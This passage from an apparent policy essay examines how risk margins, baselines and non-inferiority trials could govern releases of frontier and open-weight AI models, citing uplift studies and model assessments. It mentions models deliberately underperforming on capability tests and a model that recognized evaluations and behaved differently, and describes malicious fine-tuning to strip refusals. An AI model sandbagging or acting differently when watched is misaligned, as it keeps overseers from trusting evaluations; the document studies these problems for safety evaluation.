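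Harms from AI differ in scale just as much, so a 10% margin treats very different increases in harm as equal. Suppose a niche kind of online fraud costs its victims $2 million a year. A model that increases it by 10% adds $200,000, which hardly justifies holding back a useful product. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime, and a 10% increase in that would be $50 billion.

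In an illustrative example, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. That is 68 times the $1 billion they use as a reference point for catastrophic harm, but it is 13.6% of the baseline, so a slightly wider margin of 15% would allow it.

A proportional margin can also be far too strict. If an attack has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of killing 1,000 people, a model that doubles that chance adds 0.0001 expected deaths a year but fails any margin below 100%. If the baseline is zero, as for loss of control, the percentage increase is undefined.

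Ratios are still useful for measurement. A study may show that attackers succeed 13.6% more often with a model, even if nobody knows how many attacks there are. The developer can then multiply that increase by low and high estimates of the baseline and compare the resulting range with a margin in dollars. The cybercrime baseline could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 13.6% increase would be between $14 billion and $136 billion. Estimating the total with and without the model and subtracting would not work, because a $1 billion increase is 0.2% of the central estimate, which is too small to detect given the uncertainty.

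An absolute margin must also state which harms it covers. Koessler and colleagues cite US rocket launches, where regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the overall level about the same. An AI rule with ten separate margins of 10 deaths a year would allow a model to add up to 100 deaths a year, so it also needs a limit on the total.

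### Bringing a capability forward

A developer may argue that its model only brings forward a harm that was coming anyway. If the model adds r expected deaths a year and an equivalent would otherwise arrive after T years, release adds r × T expected deaths. With 100 expected deaths a year and an equivalent four months away, that is 100 × 4/12, or about 33. After those four months, the release adds no more expected deaths, as long as attackers would switch to the equivalent at once and gain nothing from having both.

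Suppose the margin is 40 deaths. The model passes if the equivalent is four months away (33 deaths) and fails if it is five months away (42 deaths). Few forecasts of AI releases are precise to within a month. Even AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks gives a range of 33 to 58 deaths.

The most likely arrival date is the wrong one to use, because it ignores the chance of a long delay. If there is an 80% chance that an equivalent model arrives in four months and a 20% chance that it takes three years, the average wait is 10.4 months and the expected number of added deaths is 87. A developer that uses the most likely date will report 33. Counting only the first year after release gives 47, because it leaves out most of the harm if the rival is late.

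The formula also leaves out rivals' reactions. Suppose two developers each have a model that would add 100 expected deaths a year, and each would hold its model back if the other did. Each forecasts that the other will release in four months, so it counts 33 deaths instead of 100 and goes ahead. Both forecasts come true, but only because both developers acted on them. If either had waited, the capability would have stayed off the market, so the first release adds the full 100 a year. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected models could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

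A release can also speed up rivals. If it leads a competitor to publish its next model two months early, and that model adds 300 expected deaths a year, the reaction adds 50 expected deaths to the original 33. Reactions can also reduce the harm, for instance if the release persuades a government to fund better defenses. But a developer that wants to release will find it easier to think of the helpful reactions.

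Lead time therefore helps describe how long the added risk will last, but it is a poor basis for passing a model. The decision should rest on the full 100 deaths a year, consistent with the rule that the baseline excludes models whose release is only forecast.

### Severity, reversibility and benefits

There is no established figure for AI rules to copy, and limits in other industries vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable probability ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country, so the strictest limit a drafter could borrow is 100,000 times as strict as the loosest.

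Some regulators lower the permitted probability of an accident faster than its death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Each time the toll grows tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold, so the permitted expected deaths per year fall tenfold.

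A release rule should have a separate and much smaller margin for mass-casualty events, so that a developer cannot use its whole allowance on a small chance of a pandemic. Estimates are least trustworthy for large, rare events, and a society that loses a great many people at once may not recover. Both reasons apply strongly to AI. They justify the smaller margin even though someone who cares only about expected deaths would see no difference between 1,000 deaths in one accident and 1,000 separate deaths.

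Reversibility matters because the estimate may be wrong. Suppose a developer expects a model to add 8 deaths a year and the true figure is 60. If the model is hosted and the developer withdraws it after two months, it causes about 10 deaths. If the developer has published the weights and people use them for three years, it causes 180, so the margin for open weights should be smaller. The Berkeley researchers go further and reject any policy that makes an open-weight release depend on a comparison with the developer's previous one.

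Benefits are harder to handle, because someone has to decide how much a model's benefits should widen the margin. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators tried to weigh benefits against risk numerically. They estimated from aviation how much benefit, measured by company revenue, society expects in return for the risk of one death, then applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue is a bad measure for AI because it misses much of the value of scientific advances. Using it would also give the best-selling models the widest margins.

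Help for defenders needs no special allowance, because the relative test already counts it. The $67.9 billion estimate excludes this help, but Anterola and colleagues calculate that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing. If it prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain from more sophisticated attacks. A developer that subtracts these benefits from the harm should not also use them to argue for a wider margin.

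The owner should set the margin for a whole class of models, such as hosted models or open-weight ones. If it reweighs the benefits for each release, there will be a good reason for an exception every time. Ideally a regulator would set the margin, because the company collects the revenue while other people bear most of the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, also says that the final decision on acceptable trade-offs requires public debate.

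### GAMAB and a margin of zero

The European transport principle GAMAB, "globally at least as good", allows no increase in risk, so assessors don't have to decide how large an increase is acceptable. "Globally" means that they judge the system as a whole, so a system may do worse on one hazard if it does better on another.

This principle suits an industry in which new equipment replaces old. If an equally safe train takes over a route, the expected number of deaths stays the same. But a new AI model usually joins the models already in use, so the principle could mean two things. If the developer compares the new model with an existing one, an equally dangerous model passes, even if it would nearly double the total risk. If the developer instead compares the world with and without the new model, any model that increases the total risk fails.

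The Frontier Model Forum mentions an option that resembles the looser version. Developers would commit to safety standards at least as stringent as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare them. That would stop standards from slipping. But a more capable model can do more damage each time its safeguards fail, so it could cause more harm than existing models even if its safeguards were just as strong.

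The stricter version is hard to apply because no study can show that an increase is exactly zero. A margin of zero would also discourage careful measurement, since a developer would do better with a crude test that finds nothing. The Berkeley researchers want tests sensitive enough to detect small gains in dangerous capability, and argue that developers should not suffer for finding them.

A small positive margin is more workable. For open-weight models that could contribute to mass deaths, it should be just large enough to allow for measurement error, which comes close to GAMAB in practice. But the margin should apply to each harm separately, not "globally" as in GAMAB. A model that prevents 50 deaths from attacks on hospitals and adds 40 from biological weapons reduces expected deaths by 10 only if both estimates are right, and the estimate for biological weapons is likely to be much less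 accurate.

### Burden of proof near the line

Because the estimates are uncertain, many models will not be clearly inside or outside the margin. If the margin is 10 deaths a year, a model passes if its estimated range is 4 to 8 and fails if its range is 12 to 30. If the range is 6 to 15, the result depends on who has the burden of proof.

The developer should have to show that the whole range lies within the margin. The reasons for giving it the burden of proof at the fixed limit apply here too. Putting the burden on critics would also reward developers for testing less, because less testing leaves a wider range. Suppose one developer pays for a careful study and finds that its model adds between 6 and 12, while a second does almost no testing and can narrow its range only to between 0 and 50. If critics had to prove that a model exceeds the margin, both developers would pass, and the second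 would have saved the cost of the study. When the burden is on developers, both must wait, but the first is close to passing. It can narrow its range with more evidence or lower it with better safeguards.

The objection is that for some harms the range may stay wide for years, in which case the burden of proof works as a ban. For open weights, that is a drawback worth accepting, because no one can do much after a mistake. The developer of a hosted model can instead start with vetted users, where the possible harm is smaller, and widen access as the evidence improves.

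A second, lower line also makes close calls less important. Many industries have one line above which a risk is unacceptable and another below which it needs no further action. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where the two lines are a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million chance per year that a plant will kill a given member of the public.

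A release rule could set its lines at 2 and 10 deaths. A developer whose high estimate was 9 could release its model, but only after adding every safeguard whose cost was not "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. It would therefore gain less from shaving an estimate of 11 down to 9. But "grossly disproportionate" is itself vague, as critics have long complained. That does less damage than the vagueness of "substantially", because it affects which safeguards a developer must add and cannot raise the upper line.

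### False precision, ranges and qualitative rules

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody measured their $67.9 billion figure, so anyone who put it into a rule would be claiming knowledge that does not exist. They chose most of the inputs themselves for illustration, and the true baseline could be anywhere from a fifth of the figure they use to twice that figure. Their $1 billion reference point comes from California's SB 53, which counts damage from a single incident, whereas their total covers a year of mostly small crimes.

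But an imprecise estimate can still be enough to make a decision. Across the whole range for the baseline, public access adds between about $14 billion and $136 billion in harm, which is always more than $1 billion. Whether a version restricted to vetted customers would also exceed $1 billion depends on the assumptions, but the calculation still shows what the developer would have to prove. To stay under $1 billion, the restrictions would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access, and nobody has shown that any existing scheme does this.

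A rule should therefore require low, central and high estimates and the assumptions behind them, and compare the high estimate with the margin. Experts tend to make such ranges too narrow, so at least two groups should produce them independently. A developer that gives a single figure has not met its burden of proof.

For some harms, even a range would be mostly made up. Anterola and colleagues apply the same method to biological weapons but don't give a total, because there is too little evidence. They also assign no values to the number of attempts or the deaths per attempt. An attack requires laboratory skills and materials as well as information, so a model could help a great deal with planning and barely change the chance of success.

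A qualitative rule is better in such cases, as long as it is exact. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. It contains no probability or death toll, but an engineer can check a design against it. A comparable rule for biology might be that no group of novices using the model completes a stage of the work that similar groups fail to complete with the baseline tools. This rule misses gradual improvement within a stage, so it should be used with a margin in test points.

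"No significant help to novices" is also qualitative, but "significant" is as open to interpretation as "substantially". The owner can check whether a rule has this problem by giving several people the same invented test results and asking each whether the model passes. If they disagree, the wording needs more work before anyone tests a real model.

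## Measuring whether a model stays within the margin

Once the rule's owner has set the margin, the developer has to show that the model's increase over the baseline is smaller than that margin. Running benchmarks takes days, while expert red-teaming usually takes weeks and a controlled trial with human participants can take many months. The slower methods come closer to measuring what people could do with the model, but because they take so long, a developer should save them for models that the faster methods cannot show to be within the margin.

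### Benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials

Testers give the new model and the baseline model the same benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes two results that could justify a release. The new model may be broadly weaker than one the developer already considers safe without safeguards. Or it may be about as capable as a model with effective safeguards, if the developer will give the new model similar ones. The second result doesn't justify releasing a model with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

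Benchmarks measure which model answers better, but not what a person would do with the answers. They come closest to measuring real outcomes in cybersecurity, where a model can carry out a simulated attack by itself, whereas in biology a person still has to do the laboratory work.

In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from the model. A single success proves the model can give that help, but a failure may only mean the experts ran out of time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have acted on it. Red-teaming reports also rarely compare the results with what the same person could do using a search engine. A rule can fix both problems by requiring red-teamers to continue to a defined stage of the task and similar experts to attempt the same task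 with only the baseline tools.

Experts can also look for bottlenecks, the skills whose absence stops most attackers, and test whether the model supplies them. If it supplies none of them, the model probably changes little, provided the experts chose the right bottlenecks.

A controlled trial assigns people at random to work with or without the model and counts how many succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. For a two-part release rule, one group should have only the tools in the frozen baseline, a second should have the best alternatives available today, and a third should have those alternatives plus the new model. The difference in success rate between the second and third groups is the uplift for the relative test.

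Even a trial measures a substitute for the harm. Researchers can't ask participants to build a real weapon, so they assign a safer task that needs similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that results on this task predict results on other, similar tasks, and give an R² above 0.25 as an example of sufficient predictive strength. That threshold is low, because an R² just above 0.25 leaves almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

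### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

The best-documented assessment to combine a fixed limit with a comparison is OpenAI's from August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Other developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach has a key flaw, because determined attackers can retrain a model after downloading it.

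They therefore retrained the larger model, first to stop it refusing and then to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

On one test of long answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert score of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released model would have recorded no capability.

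For the fixed limit, OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either area.

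In biology, that argument depends on the judgment that o3 was below the High threshold. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods and described o3 as close to that threshold. o3 had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests, and fell short only on finding errors in laboratory protocols. METR asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic decision, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share them. So nobody outside the company can check how far below the High threshold gpt-oss was.

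In the review, OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Within those limits, OpenAI responded fairly well. It adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR counted all six of its most urgent ones as implemented except the request for criteria.

For the relative test, OpenAI compared a retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on protocol errors, and ahead of all three by a statistically significant amount on a new troubleshooting test. On SecureBio's tests it led DeepSeek by about 3 to 5 points, even when DeepSeek could browse the web. Those tests didn't include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which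 came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

Wallace and colleagues concluded from these results that gpt-oss might marginally increase biological capabilities but "does not substantially advance the frontier." Elsewhere they call the added risk "minimal" and "small". They don't give a number for any of these words, and the abstract of the conference version, Wallace et al. (2026), is no more precise in calling the "net new harm" "limited". Before allowing for measurement error, a lead of 3 to 5 points would exceed a 2-point margin but fall within a 6-point one, and readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would have called even 8 points substantial.

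OpenAI did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools, so its own model's lead over them is probably smaller than it measured, which strengthens the case for release. But the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a skilled attacker might make gpt-oss more capable than they did.

OpenAI tested the dangerous version of the model, published most of its results and considered both halves of the rule. Wallace and colleagues wanted both halves to guard against baseline drift. But without a published limit or margin, outsiders have to trust OpenAI's interpretation of its own results.

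### Muse Glimmer, a year later

In August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a computer with 24 GB of graphics memory. Meta's assessment was lighter than OpenAI's. In the model card (*Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, on Hugging Face), Meta says its framework for frontier models did not apply, because Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than the company's larger Muse Spark. Meta assessed the model anyway and rated it "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. It inferred the cybersecurity and loss of control ratings from Muse Spark's. That is reasonable if Muse Spark's ratings did not depend on safeguards that a downloader could remove from Muse Glimmer.

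For chemistry and biology, Meta did compare the model with other open-weight models. In a copy of the card posted as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model scored below the larger Kimi K3 on all six tests, by 1.7 to 17.4 points. Meta concluded that the model was "unlikely to materially enable new threats", but it doesn't give a number for "materially" either. The card gives no confidence intervals and reports no tests of malicious fine-tuning. It refers readers to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* for its methods.

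Kimi K3 may also be the wrong comparison for amateurs, few of whom can run the largest open models. Their alternatives are models of Muse Glimmer's size, such as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. Muse Glimmer trails Gemma on four of the six tests, but on the one about laboratory protocols it scores 80.2% to Gemma's 75.8%, a lead of 4.4 points that is just inside a 5-point margin.

A light assessment is defensible for a model that is weaker than others already available. It would not be enough for Muse Spark 1.2, a more powerful model whose weights Meta promised to publish within weeks, as Ars Technica reported in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). If no stronger open model exists, a developer has to measure how much its own model adds.

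*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, finds that safety practices vary widely and that developers have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release a model openly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Researchers usually test a new drug by assuming that it makes no difference and looking for data that would be very surprising if that were true. If they don't find any, they report "no significant difference". This keeps useless drugs off the market, but in a release test it would favor the developer, which could get that result for almost any model by recruiting very few people. Suppose ten novices work with a model and ten without it, and one person in each group succeeds. The observed difference is zero, but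 the data would still be compatible with an increase of about 22 percentage points in the success rate.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the model exceeds the margin, and passes the model only if the data rule this out. It has four steps:

1. The rule's owner sets the margin, d, before anyone collects data.
2. The testers measure the success rate with the new model, p₁, and with the baseline, p₀.
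3. They calculate the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the increase.
4. The model passes only if that upper end is below d.

With n₁ and n₀ people in the two groups, the usual approximation for the last two steps is:

(p₁ − p₀) + 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀] < d

A model whose true increase equals the margin then has only about a 5% chance of passing.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to replace claims of "no significant difference" with equivalence tests, which check that an effect lies between lower and upper limits set in advance. A release rule needs only the upper limit, since there is no reason to hold back a model that makes attackers less successful.

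The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks. Suppose two models each answer about half the questions on a 100-question test correctly, and the new one leads by 3 points. The upper end of the confidence interval for that lead is about 15 points. To bring it below 5 points, the testers would need about 3,400 questions, or somewhat fewer if they compared the two models question by question. Some confidence intervals in OpenAI's assessment were several points wide, so testers could not have concluded from a measured lead of 3 to 5 points that gpt-oss was within a 5-point margin.

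### The novice biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

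The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions had ended, but these precautions meant they could not have chosen the new mark to favor either group.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, and Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. Like OpenAI, they did not define "substantially".

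Their trial was designed to detect a benefit from AI rather than to test non-inferiority, but its results can show how a non-inferiority test would work. The measured change is −1.4 percentage points. The approximation above puts the upper end of the interval at 4.9 points, just inside a 5-point margin. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable when successes are rare, puts it at 5.4 points, just outside. With one more success in the AI group, even the approximation would have given 6.5 points. The trial therefore can't settle whether the models were within a 5-point margin, and a rule should specify the formula for the interval as well as the margin.

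The trial is more informative about large effects. Its planners assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and the results make an increase that large very unlikely. The results would also fall within the 25-point threshold that the Berkeley researchers proposed for an attacker's chance of success. But so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

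After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A release rule depends on the upper end of that interval, even though the interval also includes no effect. If 20% of novices can complete a task without AI, 1.4 times that is 28%, while 2.62 times is 52%, an increase of 32 percentage points that would exceed any reasonable margin.

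Whether a model passes also depends on which outcome the rule uses. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the upper end of the interval for that increase is about 26 points. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A rule that counted partial progress might have failed models that would have come close to passing a rule based on finishing the whole workflow. Partial progress probably deserves some weight, because a real attacker can keep going for longer than eight weeks.

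Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the people without AI succeeded at it. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, overestimating both rates. A developer that relies on experts to identify the bottlenecks should expect some of their judgments to be wrong.

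The trial compared AI with no AI, so it is better evidence for a fixed limit with a frozen baseline than for a relative test against today's models. Most of the models it tested were more than a year old by late 2026. It is therefore not evidence that current models fall within any margin.

### How many people a trial needs

If the new model makes no difference and the success rate is p in both groups, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

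n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The value 1.645 gives a model at the margin at most a 5% chance of passing, and 0.842 gives a harmless model an 80% chance. The figures below come from the formula with a 5% success rate, which is close to the rate in the biology trial. The last column assumes that each participant spends 156 hours in the laboratory, the total length of that trial's 39 sessions.

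| Margin | People per group | Total people | Total laboratory hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | About 60 | About 120 | About 18,000 |
| 5 points | About 235 | About 470 | About 73,000 |
| 2 points | About 1,470 | About 2,940 | About 459,000 |
| 1 point | About 5,870 | About 11,750 | About 1.8 million |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people a trial needs. With about 76 people per group, the size of the actual trial, a harmless model would have only about a 41% chance of passing at a 5-point margin. Even that margin is not strict, since it would allow the success rate to double from 5% to 10%. A 2-point margin would be more cautious, but it would require a trial of nearly 3,000 people, which is hard to imagine running for each new model.

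Real trials would need even more people. About one in six participants in the biology trial left or missed too many sessions, so a developer would have to recruit about 280 people per group to finish with 235. If the model's true effect is to add 2 points, which a 5-point margin allows, showing that it stays within the margin takes about 770 people per group. For mass-casualty harms, the owner might also want to cut the chance of wrongly passing a model from 5% to 1%, which raises the number needed per group from 235 to about 380.

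Counting partial progress doesn't help much. If novices' scores on the hazardous-task test vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier example, a 5-point margin still requires about 200 people per group.

Developers could save money by running trials on only some models and estimating uplift for the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to learn how benchmark scores translate into uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Developers would run a new trial as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift was too high. This is sensible in the long run, but it needs many comparable trials, and the biology trial suggests that the relationship between scores and uplift is weak. AI models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

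Until those trials exist, few developers will be able to prove that a model stays within a narrow margin. They can still approve a model that scores well below a permitted alternative on every relevant evaluation, provided the alternative is equally easy to obtain and use. When a model is close to the best alternative or ahead of it, the developer needs a trial, stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The relative test is therefore strict for frontier models with open weights.

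### Which way the errors run

A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't correct a biased test. Weak elicitation, the failure to get a model's best performance, is probably the most common bias. Participants in the biology trial had four hours of training in using AI. Some barely used it during the eight weeks, and 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined attacker might do better, in which case the trial understated the uplift. But Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users succeeded more often at cell culture, so more use alone might not have changed the result.

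Models that recognize tests can bias the results in the same direction. A model that deliberately underperforms will seem to add less than it does. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, which makes its safeguards look stronger and loss of control look less likely. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognized evaluations more often than any other model it had observed. The model often described scenarios as traps and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated.

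Saturated benchmarks hide differences because every strong model scores near the top. In Meta's comparison, the four models scored between 84.8% and 89.1% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, but between 41.5% and 58.9% on a harder test of molecular biology. A developer that reported only the first test could make almost any of these models look equivalent. Tests that are too hard also hide differences. In OpenAI's assessment, every model scored zero on the simulated network attacks.

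| Problem | Effect on the measured increase | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation of the new model | Too low | Train participants well and give them time to practice |
| Weak elicitation of the baseline model | Too high | Put equal effort into both models |
| The new model refuses during a capability test | Too low | Remove refusals before testing |
| The new model underperforms on purpose | Too low | Retrain it on similar tasks and look for a sudden jump |
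| The benchmark is too easy or too hard | Too low | Use tests on which the models' scores are well apart from 0% and 100% |
| The new model saw the answers in training | Too high | Write new questions and keep them private |
| Participants drop out and count as failures | Usually too low | Also report results for those who stayed |
| The comparison group secretly uses the new model | Too low | Monitor access and ask participants afterwards |

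Dropouts visibly affected the results of the biology trial. The AI group led on cell culture by about 14 points among all participants and 17 points among those who attended nearly every session.

Most of these errors make the new model look closer to the baseline than it is. In a drug trial that looks for a benefit, such carelessness hurts the company because it makes a real benefit harder to detect. In a non-inferiority test, it helps the developer, so someone else should run the test.

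The trial should also include a group that is almost certain to do better than the others, such as novices with an expert tutor. If the tutored group does no better, the trial is not sensitive enough to show that any model stays within the margin.

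## Stopping the baseline from drifting as other developers advance

Even a perfect trial compares a model only with the alternatives that exist at the time. Once the developer releases the model, it becomes one of the alternatives for later trials. This baseline drift can greatly raise the accepted level of danger without anyone breaking the rule.

### The arithmetic of drift

On the hazardous-task test, the best alternative scores 30, the margin is 5 points and the fixed limit is 40. If every release uses the whole margin, the first scores 35 and becomes the best alternative, so the next can score 40. Under the joint reading, the drift stops there because the next step, to 45, would exceed the fixed limit. Under the waiver reading, a model scoring 45 can still be released because it is only 5 points above the best alternative, and so can every later model for the same reason. The tenth release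 would then score 80, or the ninth if the first developer went straight to 40, which the waiver reading allows.

If the rule instead freezes the baseline at 30, no release can ever score more than 35.

The later releases also matter far more than the early ones. In the earlier example of a ten-step task, going from 75 to 80 raises a novice's chance of finishing by about 5 percentage points, more than 2,000 times as much as going from 30 to 35. Both releases use the same margin, and by the time someone proposes the tenth release, reviewers have nine precedents for approving it.

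The joint reading caps each model's score but not total harm. Suppose the margin is 10 expected deaths a year, and developers release ten models that all score 40 or less. Each adds 10 deaths a year because it reaches people who weren't using a similar model before. Every model passes both tests, yet together they add 100 deaths a year. This is most likely for accidents and loss of control, where harms from different models add up.

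How fast the total grows depends partly on whether the margin is a fixed amount or a percentage. A fixed margin, measured in points or deaths, adds the same amount with each release, while a 10% margin compounds, so each release adds more than the one before. A percentage margin therefore produces the exponential growth that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns about. Growth can also accelerate under a fixed margin if developers release more models each year.

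Measurement error can raise the baseline even if no model has improved. Suppose five available models each have a true score of 30, but each test result has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the five results will be about 33.5 on average. If the rule allows scores up to 5 points above the baseline, a developer that uses this result can release a model scoring 38.5, although the intended limit was 35. Retesting the highest-scoring model and using only the new result removes most of this error.

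### How fast the alternatives improve

Data on general capability give a rough idea of how fast other developers advance. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

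At one full-margin release every seven weeks, the best alternative in the running example would go from 30 to 40 in 14 weeks. Under the waiver reading, it would reach 80 in about 16 months. To illustrate compounding, 17 increases of 10% multiply the starting level by about five. This doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI became, because the count of 17 leaves out how far ahead each leader was and includes cases where a developer overtook its own earlier model.

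An open-weight release needs a baseline of other open-weight models, which trail the closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. The estimate in months may understate the gap, because Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

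The index also shows how small steps add up. In Epoch AI's data, each of these five open-weight models scored higher than the one above it:

| Model | Release | Index score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | |
| Qwen3-235B (updated version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
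| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

The confidence interval for each score is at least 9 points wide, so no single gain is clearly larger than the uncertainty. Someone who compared each model only with the one before it could have called every gain insubstantial. Yet the gains added up to 9.4 points in under a year, more than the 8-point gap between the open and closed models. The scores measure general capability, so the gains don't show that expected harm rose by a similar amount.

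There are more direct comparisons for cybersecurity. AISI reported in July 2026 that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that its results don't carry over to other capabilities, and its estimate for 2026 rests on only two open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. The two organizations used different tests, so the larger figure does not show that the lag has grown again.

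The best open-weight model for cyberattacks has changed quickly as well. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable when it came out in June 2026. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 then beat it in joint British and American tests, and by October GLM-5.3 was leading Epoch AI's cyber index. A controlled trial that used GLM-5.2 as its baseline in June could have been out of date before it produced results.

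In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain why the baseline is likely to keep moving. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Falling costs let more developers reach capabilities that only the richest could reach before. They also let the richest developers push the frontier further on the same budget.

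Their model is conceptual and assumes that people can use only AI models they train themselves. Publishing weights breaks that assumption, because everyone who can run a released model gets its capabilities without waiting for training costs to fall. An open-weight release can therefore raise the baseline for small groups as much as several years of falling training costs would.

### Gradual accumulation and sudden defection

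Williams and colleagues distinguish two ways comparisons with competitors can erode safety. In a "boiling frog" dynamic, many developers each accept a small increase in risk, and nobody notices how much the total has grown. In a "race to the bottom", one developer abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business.

In the running example, gradual accumulation takes ten releases to reach 80. But if a careless developer publishes the weights of a model scoring 60, every other developer can release a model scoring 65 the next day under the waiver reading. The joint reading still holds them to the fixed limit of 40, but its relative test no longer restrains anyone, since every model under that limit now scores below the best alternative.

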